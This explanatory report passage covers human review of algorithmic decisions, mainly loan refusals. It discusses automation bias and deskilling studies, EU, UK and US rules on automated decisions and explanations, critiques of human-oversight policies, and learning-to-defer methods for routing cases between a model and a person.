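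When the proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades missed the fair grade by an average of 1.38 points if the proposal was labeled as a colleague's and 1.58 points if it was labeled as an algorithm's. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics increased the difference to 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average error under the colleague label. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, with average errors of 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an algorithm.

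The AI label distorted the teachers' grades less than the proposed grade itself did. The proposal was three points off, and on average about half of that error or more remained under either label. The teachers could see what was wrong and were free to change it, so they had epistemic access and causal power. They may have lacked a reason to make an effort, since the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. A teacher grading her own pupils would have more at stake, though she would rarely have such a convenient list.

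Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the label's effect to teachers' belief in the algorithm's ability. This is doubtful, because they also report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios, and teachers gave these ratings only after grading. The effect was significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain. It is clearer that general wariness did not protect teachers enough, since the label had an effect even though their average willingness to let AI grade was −1 on a scale from −5 to +5.

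If loan officers behave the same way, they will be slightly less likely to correct a model's mistaken loan refusal than a colleague's, and they may be poor at correcting either.

### Why reviewers stop looking

Seeing a machine perform well encourages automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced readers, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group misjudged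 more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The suggestions were simulated and were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the exact rates wouldn't apply in a real clinic.

Some inattention is reasonable. The reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues implies that if the officer values catching a mistake at an hour of her time and the model is wrong on 2% of files, she should spend at most 2% of an hour, or 72 seconds, checking each file. If a new version is wrong on 0.1%, she should spend at most 3.6 seconds. At forty files an hour, she would then encounter a mistake about once every 25 hours. Inattention that has no bad consequences for a while can lead to what Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Sterz and colleagues, call "learned carelessness". However, the 0.1% describes the model's past performance, and one reason to employ a reviewer is that the error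 rate may change.

A heavy workload makes this worse. Forty files an hour leaves 90 seconds for each, so a three-minute call to an applicant's employer uses up the time for two files. The officer has to choose which applicants to check before she knows which of the model's estimates are wrong, and the easiest guide is the estimate itself. If the model assigns high confidence to a wrong estimate, she is unlikely to make the call.

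Reviewers can also trust an AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while more information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Telling all reviewers to be more suspicious could therefore make some of them worse. When an algorithm's errors are rare, reviewers see many more correct outputs than mistakes, so wrongful overturns are probably often the larger danger.

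### Do reviewers lose their skill?

One of Bainbridge's ironies was that automation deprives operators of the practice they need for when it fails. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

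The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. He also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to draw a box on the screen might search less actively without it. A change of habit would be just as bad for patients as a loss of skill, but it should be easier to reverse.

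Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, describe the change as "skill reallocation", in which doctors get less practice at tasks a tool does reliably and focus more on other parts of the job. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the ability to work without the tool, and recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

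A prospective trial in Norway has since found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three phases. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, so the AI helped them while they used it. Some of them did few examinations in the last phase, however, and after adjusting for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a polyp were about the same in the last phase as in the first, so there was no measurable learning.

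Across all 13 doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after they stopped using the AI were 0.95 times the odds before they started (interval 0.82 to 1.11). The Polish figure, for adenomas, was 0.69, well outside that range. The trials used different software and measures, and the Norwegian doctors stopped using the AI altogether instead of switching between days with and without it. The Norwegian result makes a rapid general loss of skill less likely, but it doesn't show what would happen to doctors who train with an AI from the start and never work without one.

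### Testing the remedies

Asking reviewers to form a view first has had mixed results. It made no overall difference to performance in the heart-sound trial, but Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before deciding for themselves. Pricing apartments first helped people correct a faulty model, while most of the farming analysts who had stated a preference gave it up when the agent disagreed. A reviewer who has answered independently can see that she disagrees with the AI, but she still has to work out which of them is right. Even so, a bank may want officers to record their own answers first, because otherwise it can't compare their unaided judgment with the model's. Schlicker and colleagues say the extra practice might also help preserve skills, although it takes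 time.

Incentives change what reviewers do, though not always for the better. The maze-solvers accepted fewer wrong answers when right ones paid more, but Chan's participants avoided uncomfortable explanations more often when their pay depended on repayment. Having to justify decisions can also help or hurt. Sterz and colleagues expect it to make reviewers more attentive, but warn that someone who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand. Allan Tucker, another of the specialists quoted by the Science Media Centre, makes a similar point about doctors who imagine having to defend a decision to overrule an AI. A bank could remove this bias by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the officer agrees with the model. Some reluctance to override may still be useful when errors are rare. If a form halved both the errors the officer catches and the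 correct decisions she overturns, the bank would have 37 or 38 errors instead of 55, though still more than the 20 the model makes alone.

Feedback seems promising when people also see explanations, but the evidence is thin, and seeing outcomes isn't always enough. Digital Health Insights reports on experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, in one of which patients recovered equally often with and without a treatment. The doctors didn't notice that it had no effect, even though they saw that patients had not healed, and they were no better than laypeople at spotting the AI's errors in classifying patients. A reviewer who gets outcomes one by one has to work out the comparison herself, so a bank would do better to show her a summary of how her overrides turned out. General training looks weaker. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* lists a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short course in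 AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance. According to Sterz and colleagues, training in which people practise on actual system errors has more support.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) proposes testing individual reviewers by planting known errors in their work and measuring how many they catch. This is quicker than waiting for real mistakes, since at a 2% error rate a bank would have to check 5,000 files to find 100 mistakes. The test needs a fairly large number of planted errors, because a reviewer who catches 14 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The catch rate alone is also misleading, because a reviewer who overturned every decision would score 100%. The bank therefore needs to include files it knows the model got right and count how many of those the reviewer overturns. Neely offers no evidence that planting errors improves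 reviewing, and reviewers who expect planted errors may look harder than they otherwise would.

In theory, giving reviewers fewer cases reduces errors, provided the model is wrong more often in those cases than in the rest. Reviewing 1,000 files at forty an hour takes 25 hours. If the officer spent the same time on 100 files, she would have 15 minutes for each. Suppose those 100 include 12 of the model's 20 mistakes. Even if she did no better with the extra time, she would correct about 8 of them and wrongly overturn about 4 of the 88 right decisions, so the total would fall from 20 errors to 16. If the bank picked the 100 at random, they would contain only 2 mistakes, and her review would again add more errors than it removed.

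Random samples can also show whether the system as a whole has begun to fail. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal for experts to audit random samples of a medical AI's work over time, and Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to notice a malfunction. The officer's overrides can help detect such a failure even if they never take effect. In a sample of 500 decisions, she would object to about 32 if the model were wrong on 2% of cases, and to about 58 if its error rate had risen to 10%. Chance alone would seldom move the count by more than about 10.

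The heart-sound trial suggests that such a count could reveal a failure that the reviewers themselves miss. In the first block, the AI was right on 90% of recordings and participants scored 81%, so they disagreed with it at most 29% of the time. In the last block they disagreed with it 58% of the time, at least twice as often, yet most of them did not report that it had become less reliable.

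## What does the law require of human oversight and explanation?

When a lender refuses a loan using only a model, EU and UK law give the applicant the right to information about the decision and to have a person reconsider it. When an employee signs the refusal, some of those rights depend on whether the employee's involvement was meaningful, which the applicant usually can't tell. The EU's AI Act adds duties for the companies that build and use such models, but legislators postponed most of these duties in July 2026. In the United States, lenders must give reasons for a refusal whether a person or a model made the decision.

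### Decisions by a machine alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to points tables like Burgess's parole score as well as to neural networks. Article 22 prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

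The prohibition has three exceptions. A bank may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if he explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards allows it. When the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let him obtain human intervention, express his point of view and contest the decision. These rights give the applicant who has returned from parental leave a way to get his private information to someone who can act on it.

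Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve decisions as a formality. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the model's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The guidelines don't bind courts, but a bank that ignores them is taking a risk.

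Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it as part of a wider revision of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the change, describes it as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, seemed to drop the amendment, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations come next, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 applies until they produce a new law.

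### When a score is the decision

Banks often buy credit scores from another company, which raises the question of who made the lending decision. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

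The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

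The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between two companies, but the court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on the score for the article to apply. Article 22 covers a lender that refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off, but may not cover one that treats the score as one of six considerations.

### What an explanation must contain

Someone subject to a solely automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. In February 2025, the Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment.

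The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

That is close to a counterfactual explanation. Once the loan applicant knows that €300 more a month would have been enough, he can use his right under Article 22 to reply that he already earns it.

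Because the court emphasizes what the company *actually* did, a written rationale that does not reflect how the decision was made would not meet its standard, however concise and intelligible it was. But neither the applicant nor the employee who sends the rationale could tell that it failed to do so.

A company can still claim trade secrecy, but it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see.

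### Duties for builders and users

The AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one. The Act's strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A points table whose rules people wrote by hand would probably fall outside the Act's definition of AI, though the GDPR would still cover it.

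Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months where they control them, and tell people that they are subject to the system. Article 26 adjusts some of these duties for banks, which already have governance duties under financial law.

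Competence and authority correspond roughly to epistemic access and causal power, two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. "Support" might include enough time to do the work. But neither article covers maximum workloads or how a bank should pay its reviewers, so an officer who reviews forty files an hour and gets a bonus for closing them could have all the qualifications Article 26 lists.

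Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives the person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right covers decisions in which a human took a real part, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

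### When the high-risk duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses delayed to December 2027. According to the regulation's preamble, the technical standards needed for compliance and the national authorities that would supervise companies were both late. The delay covers Articles 14 and 26.

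Many existing systems may remain exempt for longer. If a provider puts a system on the market before the new date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The preamble extends this exemption to later copies of the same model. A bank that buys a scoring product in 2029 could therefore be exempt if the provider first sold it lawfully in 2027 and has not changed its design since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private lenders have no such deadline.

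Whether Article 86 applies yet is less clear. It is in a different chapter, which the 2026 regulation did not postpone, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. If an applicant relied on Article 86 today, the bank would probably dispute that it applies.

The same regulation weakened the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. However, the regulation also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could define "effectively" more precisely.

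The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive may matter sooner to people seeking loans, because national rules under it were due to apply from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000. Whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for an explanation, give their point of view and request a review of the decision, even if an employee made it.

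### The British test and an American contrast

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Lenders may now generally automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

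Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the lender must give the applicant information about the decision and let him make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These are much the same rights as in the EU, but a British lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract or that the applicant consented.

The safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. To assess this, a lender must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. A credit score is a clear example, so an employee who only follows the score will find it hard to show meaningful involvement. The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations specifying what counts. British courts may take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings into account but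 don't have to follow them.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders that refuse credit to give applicants the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. Saying that an applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The duty applies to refusals whatever technology the lender used, so no one has to establish whether an employee's involvement was meaningful.

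However, the explanation required in the United States may contain little detail. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. He might learn that his income was the problem but not that another €300 a month would have been enough. Regulation B also does not entitle him to have a person reconsider the refusal.

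### One refusal, with and without a signature

Suppose the bank refuses the loan because the model's estimate is above the bank's limit. In one version the refusal goes out automatically, and in the other an employee signs it, as she signs every refusal the model recommends.

| Rule | The model refuses alone | An employee signs whatever the model proposes |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The bank needs an exception to the prohibition. He can get an explanation and, under the contract or consent exception, a human review. | The same, if her signature has no real influence on the result |
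| EU consumer credit directive | He can get an explanation, give his view and request a review. | The same |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Adds little, because other EU law already provides an explanation | Explains the AI's role, where other EU law doesn't and once the article takes effect in practice |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | He gets information, and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. | The same, unless her involvement was meaningful |
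| US Regulation B | He can get the specific principal reasons. | The same |

When a bank employee signs a model's decision without reviewing it, the law applies in very nearly the same way, but the applicant has to argue something different. He could simply invoke Article 22 of the GDPR if the model had acted alone. With a signature on the letter, the bank can reply that a person decided, and the evidence against that is in the bank's own records.

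The SCHUFA ruling helps him most if the score came from another company, because the score itself may then count as a decision, whatever the employee did. If the bank built the model itself, as in this example, the ruling applies less directly and the argument is more likely to depend on her role.

Suppose that the employee really considers the file but refuses the loan without knowing about the parental leave, the most important fact. Articles 22 and 22C no longer apply, because a human made the decision. In the EU, the consumer credit directive would still let the applicant request a review. UK data protection law would not, but he could ask for a copy of his personal data, which should include the score.

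An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer's involvement was meaningful. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites an audit which found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That rate could reflect rubber-stamping, but a perfect reviewer would agree just as often with a system that was right 95% of the time. The useful evidence is what reviewers do when the system is wrong.

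### Green's objection

Most of these rules assume that a capable person will notice when the algorithm is wrong. Ben Green disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that all three approaches rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, such as judging an algorithm's quality and deciding when to override it.

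His second criticism is that if oversight doesn't work but everyone believes it does, it makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use. An agency can answer concerns about its system by pointing to the official who checks it, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. The rule then does harm, because without it the agency might have had to defend the algorithm itself.

The experiments on reviewers considerably support Green's first criticism, though they don't show that oversight always fails. EDPS describes another experiment, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The participants were no more inclined to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. The second criticism is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems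 agencies would have abandoned if they couldn't have promised human oversight. The criticism is plausible for a system that would be unacceptable without a reviewer, but weaker for one that already makes fewer errors than the officials it replaces.

Green proposed moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and give evidence that any planned human oversight would work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

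The AI Act contains part of this idea. Article 27 requires public bodies, and lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness, to assess the AI's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe their oversight measures and notify the supervising authority of the results. But they need not show that the measures work, nobody has to approve the assessment, and legislators have postponed the part of the Act that contains this duty. For private lenders, approval by a financial regulator would make more sense than a public vote on a scoring model.

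### Can a regulator test oversight?

One reply to Green is that a requirement people often fail to meet can still be a good one if someone checks whether they meet it. The EDPS's September 2025 guidance moves towards such checks. It treats oversight as effective only if it has a real, positive effect on outcomes, and recommends regular external audits of how much reviewers depend on the system, whether they have enough time and whether the organisation welcomes disagreement.

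The guidance also describes a technique from airport security called Threat Image Projection. The software occasionally inserts a fake weapon into an X-ray image and immediately shows the screener whether she caught it. This keeps screeners alert and records their performance. A bank could do the same with loan files, much as Neely proposes.

EDPS accepts much of Green's case. It warns against using reviewers to excuse a defective algorithm, and presents six principles from the legal scholar Johann Laux (2023), who recommends designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may be biased or mistaken. Two of the principles are that organisations should justify deploying a system, including why it is necessary, and that they should publish the results of tests of their human oversight. Green also wants evidence that oversight works, so the two positions are closer than they first seem.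 But he wants that evidence before anyone uses the system, and he wants the public to be able to refuse the system.

Compliance with human oversight requirements is hard to test. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, contrast checklists, which take few resources but may not show whether oversight works, with experiments, which are informative but take many resources and are specific to one setting. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that the bank has an override button, a training course and a named reviewer, but this doesn't show that the reviewer catches mistakes.

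Testing whether an officer's review reduces mistakes is expensive partly because it takes many files. Suppose the model makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 files, and the officer corrects 14 but adds 9 of her own, leaving 15. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that improvement from luck at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need roughly 7,000 files with known right answers. Planting mistakes would take far fewer files. With either method, a new version of the model, a heavier workload or a different group of applicants could make the result out of date.

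Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or a maximum number of correct decisions they may overturn either. A single figure for every use would make little sense, since missing a cancer and refusing a loan have different consequences. But the law could at least require a bank to choose its own figures in advance, justify them and report whether its reviewers met them.

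The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions and apply effective oversight. The presumption is sensible, but offering oversight as the remedy is circular, because heavy reliance is often a sign that oversight has already failed. The EDPS also states that its guidance is not a legal interpretation, so a bank can't treat it as one.

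The 2018 guidelines on Article 22 suggest that if tests show the officer's signature has no real influence on refusals, the bank should treat the refusals as solely automated, find an exception that permits them, and tell applicants that they can contest the result. The bank would then have a reason to make the officer's review effective or to stop presenting it as a safeguard.

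## How can a system choose which cases to leave to a person?

For each case, a system can compare its own chance of being right with the person's, and defer when the person's is higher. The person's chance is hard to estimate, especially when she relies on facts the system doesn't have. Sorting cases can still save a lot of work. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, an AI's risk scores determined whether one radiologist or two read each scan, and the radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings.

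### The deferral rule

A deferral system has a classifier and a router. The classifier gives each possible answer a probability, such as 82% for repayment and 18% for default. The router, which researchers often call a rejector, either accepts the classifier's answer or passes the case to a person.

To compare routers, researchers assign a loss to each answer. In the simplest version, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, whoever gives it, and a right answer has a loss of 0. Let *m* be the probability of the classifier's most likely answer, and *h* the person's chance of being right on files like this one. The expected loss is 1 − *m* if the classifier decides and 1 − *h* if the person does, so deferring gives a lower expected loss exactly when *h* is greater than *m*. Following this rule on every file gives the fewest errors overall, as long as the person has time for all the files sent to her.

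If the classifier's probabilities were exact, nobody could predict better from the same file, for the reason Recht gave about Meehl's tables. Nalisnick and colleagues note that the person could then be the better choice only if she knew something that wasn't in the file. Real classifiers are imperfect, so she may also be better at interpreting the file itself.

Unequal error costs can change which files the system should defer. Suppose the officer approves 80% of applicants who repay and 40% of those who default, and that these rates hold for people like the applicant with an 18% chance of default. Her chance of being right about him is 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.6, or about 76%. If all errors cost the same, the system should keep the file and lend, because its prediction that he will repay has an 82% chance of being right.

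But the bank refuses anyone above 15%, which makes sense only if a default costs it about 5.7 times as much as turning away a good customer (0.85 ÷ 0.15). Counting a lost good customer as 1, the expected cost is 1.02 if the system lends, 0.82 if it refuses, and about 0.57 if the officer decides (0.18 × 0.4 × 5.7 + 0.82 × 0.2). The file should now go to her, unless her time costs more than the 0.25 she saves.

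### Three kinds of applicant

Suppose a bank has three equally common kinds of applicant, and all errors cost the same. The table shows how often the model and the officer are right about each kind. It also shows the results of two routers, one that estimates the officer's accuracy correctly and one that underestimates it for self-employed applicants.

| Applicants | Model alone | Officer alone | Correct routing | Officer underrated |
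|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term employees | 95% | 85% | 95% (model) | 95% (model) |
| Self-employed | 70% | 80% | 80% (officer) | 70% (model) |
| Recent fall in income | 60% | 75% | 75% (officer) | 75% (officer) |
| Average | 75% | 80% | 83% | 80% |

Correct routing achieves synergy because it outperforms the officer by about 3 percentage points and the model by 8. If the bank had to use either the officer or the model for every file, it would choose the officer and lose the model's advantage on long-term employees.

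Now suppose the system has few records of the officer's work with self-employed applicants and estimates her accuracy on them at 65%. Since the model is right on 70% of them, the system keeps those files. Overall accuracy falls to 80%, no better than the officer's accuracy alone.

The estimate only needs to fall on the correct side of the model's 70%. An estimate of 71% is nine points too low but does no harm, while an estimate of 69% loses the full ten points on every self-employed applicant.

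### Training the router

A system has to learn from past cases which kinds the person handles well. Many methods train the classifier and the router together, so that the classifier can concentrate on the cases it will keep. Training adjusts the system's parameters in small steps, each meant to reduce the penalty for errors. But a small step usually leaves every decision the same, so the error count doesn't change and can't be used to choose the next adjustment. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother penalty that stands in for the error count (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025).

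Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer*, trace the approach to Madras and colleagues (2018), whose training objective included the person's decisions as well as the model's. However, minimising its surrogate loss didn't necessarily lead to the best deferral rule.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) solved this problem by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. A loan classifier then chooses among repay, default and defer. For each past file, training raises the score of the outcome that occurred, and also raises the score of "defer" if the officer was right about that file. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the optimal rule.

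Mozannar and colleagues showed in 2023 that when models have limited flexibility, as real ones do, the method can miss a perfect combination of classifier and router even when one is available. According to Mao and colleagues, later surrogate losses fixed this for a single expert, and their own 2025 paper extends the guarantee to several experts. The paper also covers two-stage training, which leaves an existing classifier unchanged and trains only the router. This would suit a bank that bought its model from another company.

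Even with these guarantees, each training file must include both the officer's unaided decision and the right answer, and banks often have only one.

In Bary and colleagues' experiments, the standard methods needed every expert to label 8,000 images of skin lesions or 50,000 everyday photographs. These methods may also need extensive retraining when the team of experts changes. Bary and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require training the router, the part of the system that assigns each case. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a set of plausible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. If the set contains only one answer, the system uses it. If there are several, the system sends the case to the expert with the best record of telling those answers apart.

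The method needed 840 labels per expert for the skin lesions and 1,500 for the photographs. It was about as accurate as the standard methods on the photographs, and more accurate than all of them on the skin lesions with two of the three models tested. But the skin experts were simulated with fixed error rates, so the experiment can't show how well the method works when a dermatologist gets tired or improves with practice.

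The method also defers whenever the model's confidence is low, without checking whether a person would do better. This would work for the three kinds of applicant, because the officer is better on both kinds that are difficult for the model. But it would waste her time on files that are hard for everyone.

### When the person can't take every file

Correct routing sends the officer two-thirds of the files. Suppose she has time for only one-third. She improves on the model by 15 points for applicants whose income recently fell and by 10 for the self-employed, so she should take the applicants whose income fell. Overall accuracy is then 80%.

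Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, prove a general version of this rule. If a system may consult a person on at most a given share of cases, it should choose those where the person reduces the expected loss the most, and leave out any where the person doesn't help. These are not always the cases where the model is least confident. If the officer were right on only 62% of applicants with a recent fall in income, she would raise accuracy there by 2 points, and her time would be better spent on the self-employed.

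A limit on the average share of deferred files doesn't prevent a backlog on a busy day. Some newer methods therefore take each expert's capacity into account. Bary and colleagues cite one by Alves and colleagues (2024) that also treats some errors as more serious than others.

Routing may also change the officer's accuracy. Her record comes from a mix of easy and hard files, but once the system keeps the easy ones, she handles only hard ones. She may get better at them with practice, or she may get tired and start to expect trouble in every file. The bank would need to keep measuring her accuracy after introducing the system.

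### What the router can't see

Calibration on average isn't enough to route cases well, just as it isn't enough for the fixed rules in Peng and colleagues' theorem. The officer's accuracy on self-employed applicants averages 80%, but it could vary widely among them. Suppose she used to run a shop, and judges 95% of shopkeepers correctly but only 65% of other self-employed applicants, with equal numbers in each group. The model judges 70% of each group correctly. A router that uses only her 80% average sends her all the self-employed applicants. Sending her only the shopkeepers and leaving the rest to the model would raise accuracy on the self-employed from 80% to 82.5%.

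In June 2026, Nalisnick and colleagues worked out how finely the router must distinguish between cases. They assume that it has the model's probabilities and an estimate of the person's accuracy that is correct on average for each group of cases it distinguishes. They prove that such a router minimises errors if and only if no group mixes cases where the person is more likely to be right with cases where the model is. The router treats every case in a group the same way, so it sends some cases in a mixed group to the party less likely to be right. A group can be broad if the same party is better throughout it.

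The more specialised the person's knowledge, the more closely the router has to model it. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a router that fully captured this knowledge might make the person unnecessary, because the system could use it to predict the outcome itself.

The file would probably show that an applicant runs a shop. Parental leave is a harder problem because it isn't in the file. Suppose the officer has talked to half of the applicants with a recent fall in income. She is right about 95% of those and 55% of the rest, which gives her average of 75%, while the model is right about 60% of each group. The best policy would leave her the people she has talked to and give the others to the model, for an accuracy of 77.5%. If the two groups have identical files, no router that uses only the files can separate them, however much data the bank collects. The best it can do is send her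 everyone, which gives 75%.

Nalisnick and colleagues show that this loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether the person or the model would decide better. In the loan case, a bank could recover much of the loss by adding a box for officers to tick when they have talked to an applicant. The system would need only a record that the officer had learned something, not the details. The officer could also choose which files to handle herself, if people are good at judging when they know better than a model.

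### Asking a question instead

When a system hands a file to the officer, the officer's judgment replaces the model's, even if each has information the other lacks. Pugnana and colleagues show with a simple example how much accuracy this can lose. In a loan version of their example, four decisions are equally likely to be right, and identifying the right one takes two facts. Only the model has information on whether the applicant's debts are high, and only the officer knows whether his fall in income is temporary. Each fact narrows the four decisions to two, so the model and the officer are each right half the time. No routing rule can do better than 50%, because every file is still decided using only one of the facts. If the system instead prompts the officer to enter whether the fall in income is temporary, the model has both facts and is right every time.

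A method called learning to ask trains two models, a standard one and an enriched one that also uses a person's input, such as a fact, a test result or a statement of how sure the person is. A selection rule decides when to request that input. Ordinary deferral is the special case in which the input is a decision and the enriched model copies it, so with ideal training, learning to ask can never do worse than deferral. In experiments, it did better than deferral when people gave richer input than a bare decision.

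In the medical example they cite, a standard risk score for bleeding in the gut uses nine variables, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners. Physicians do consider this, so a system could ask about it without handing over the whole decision.

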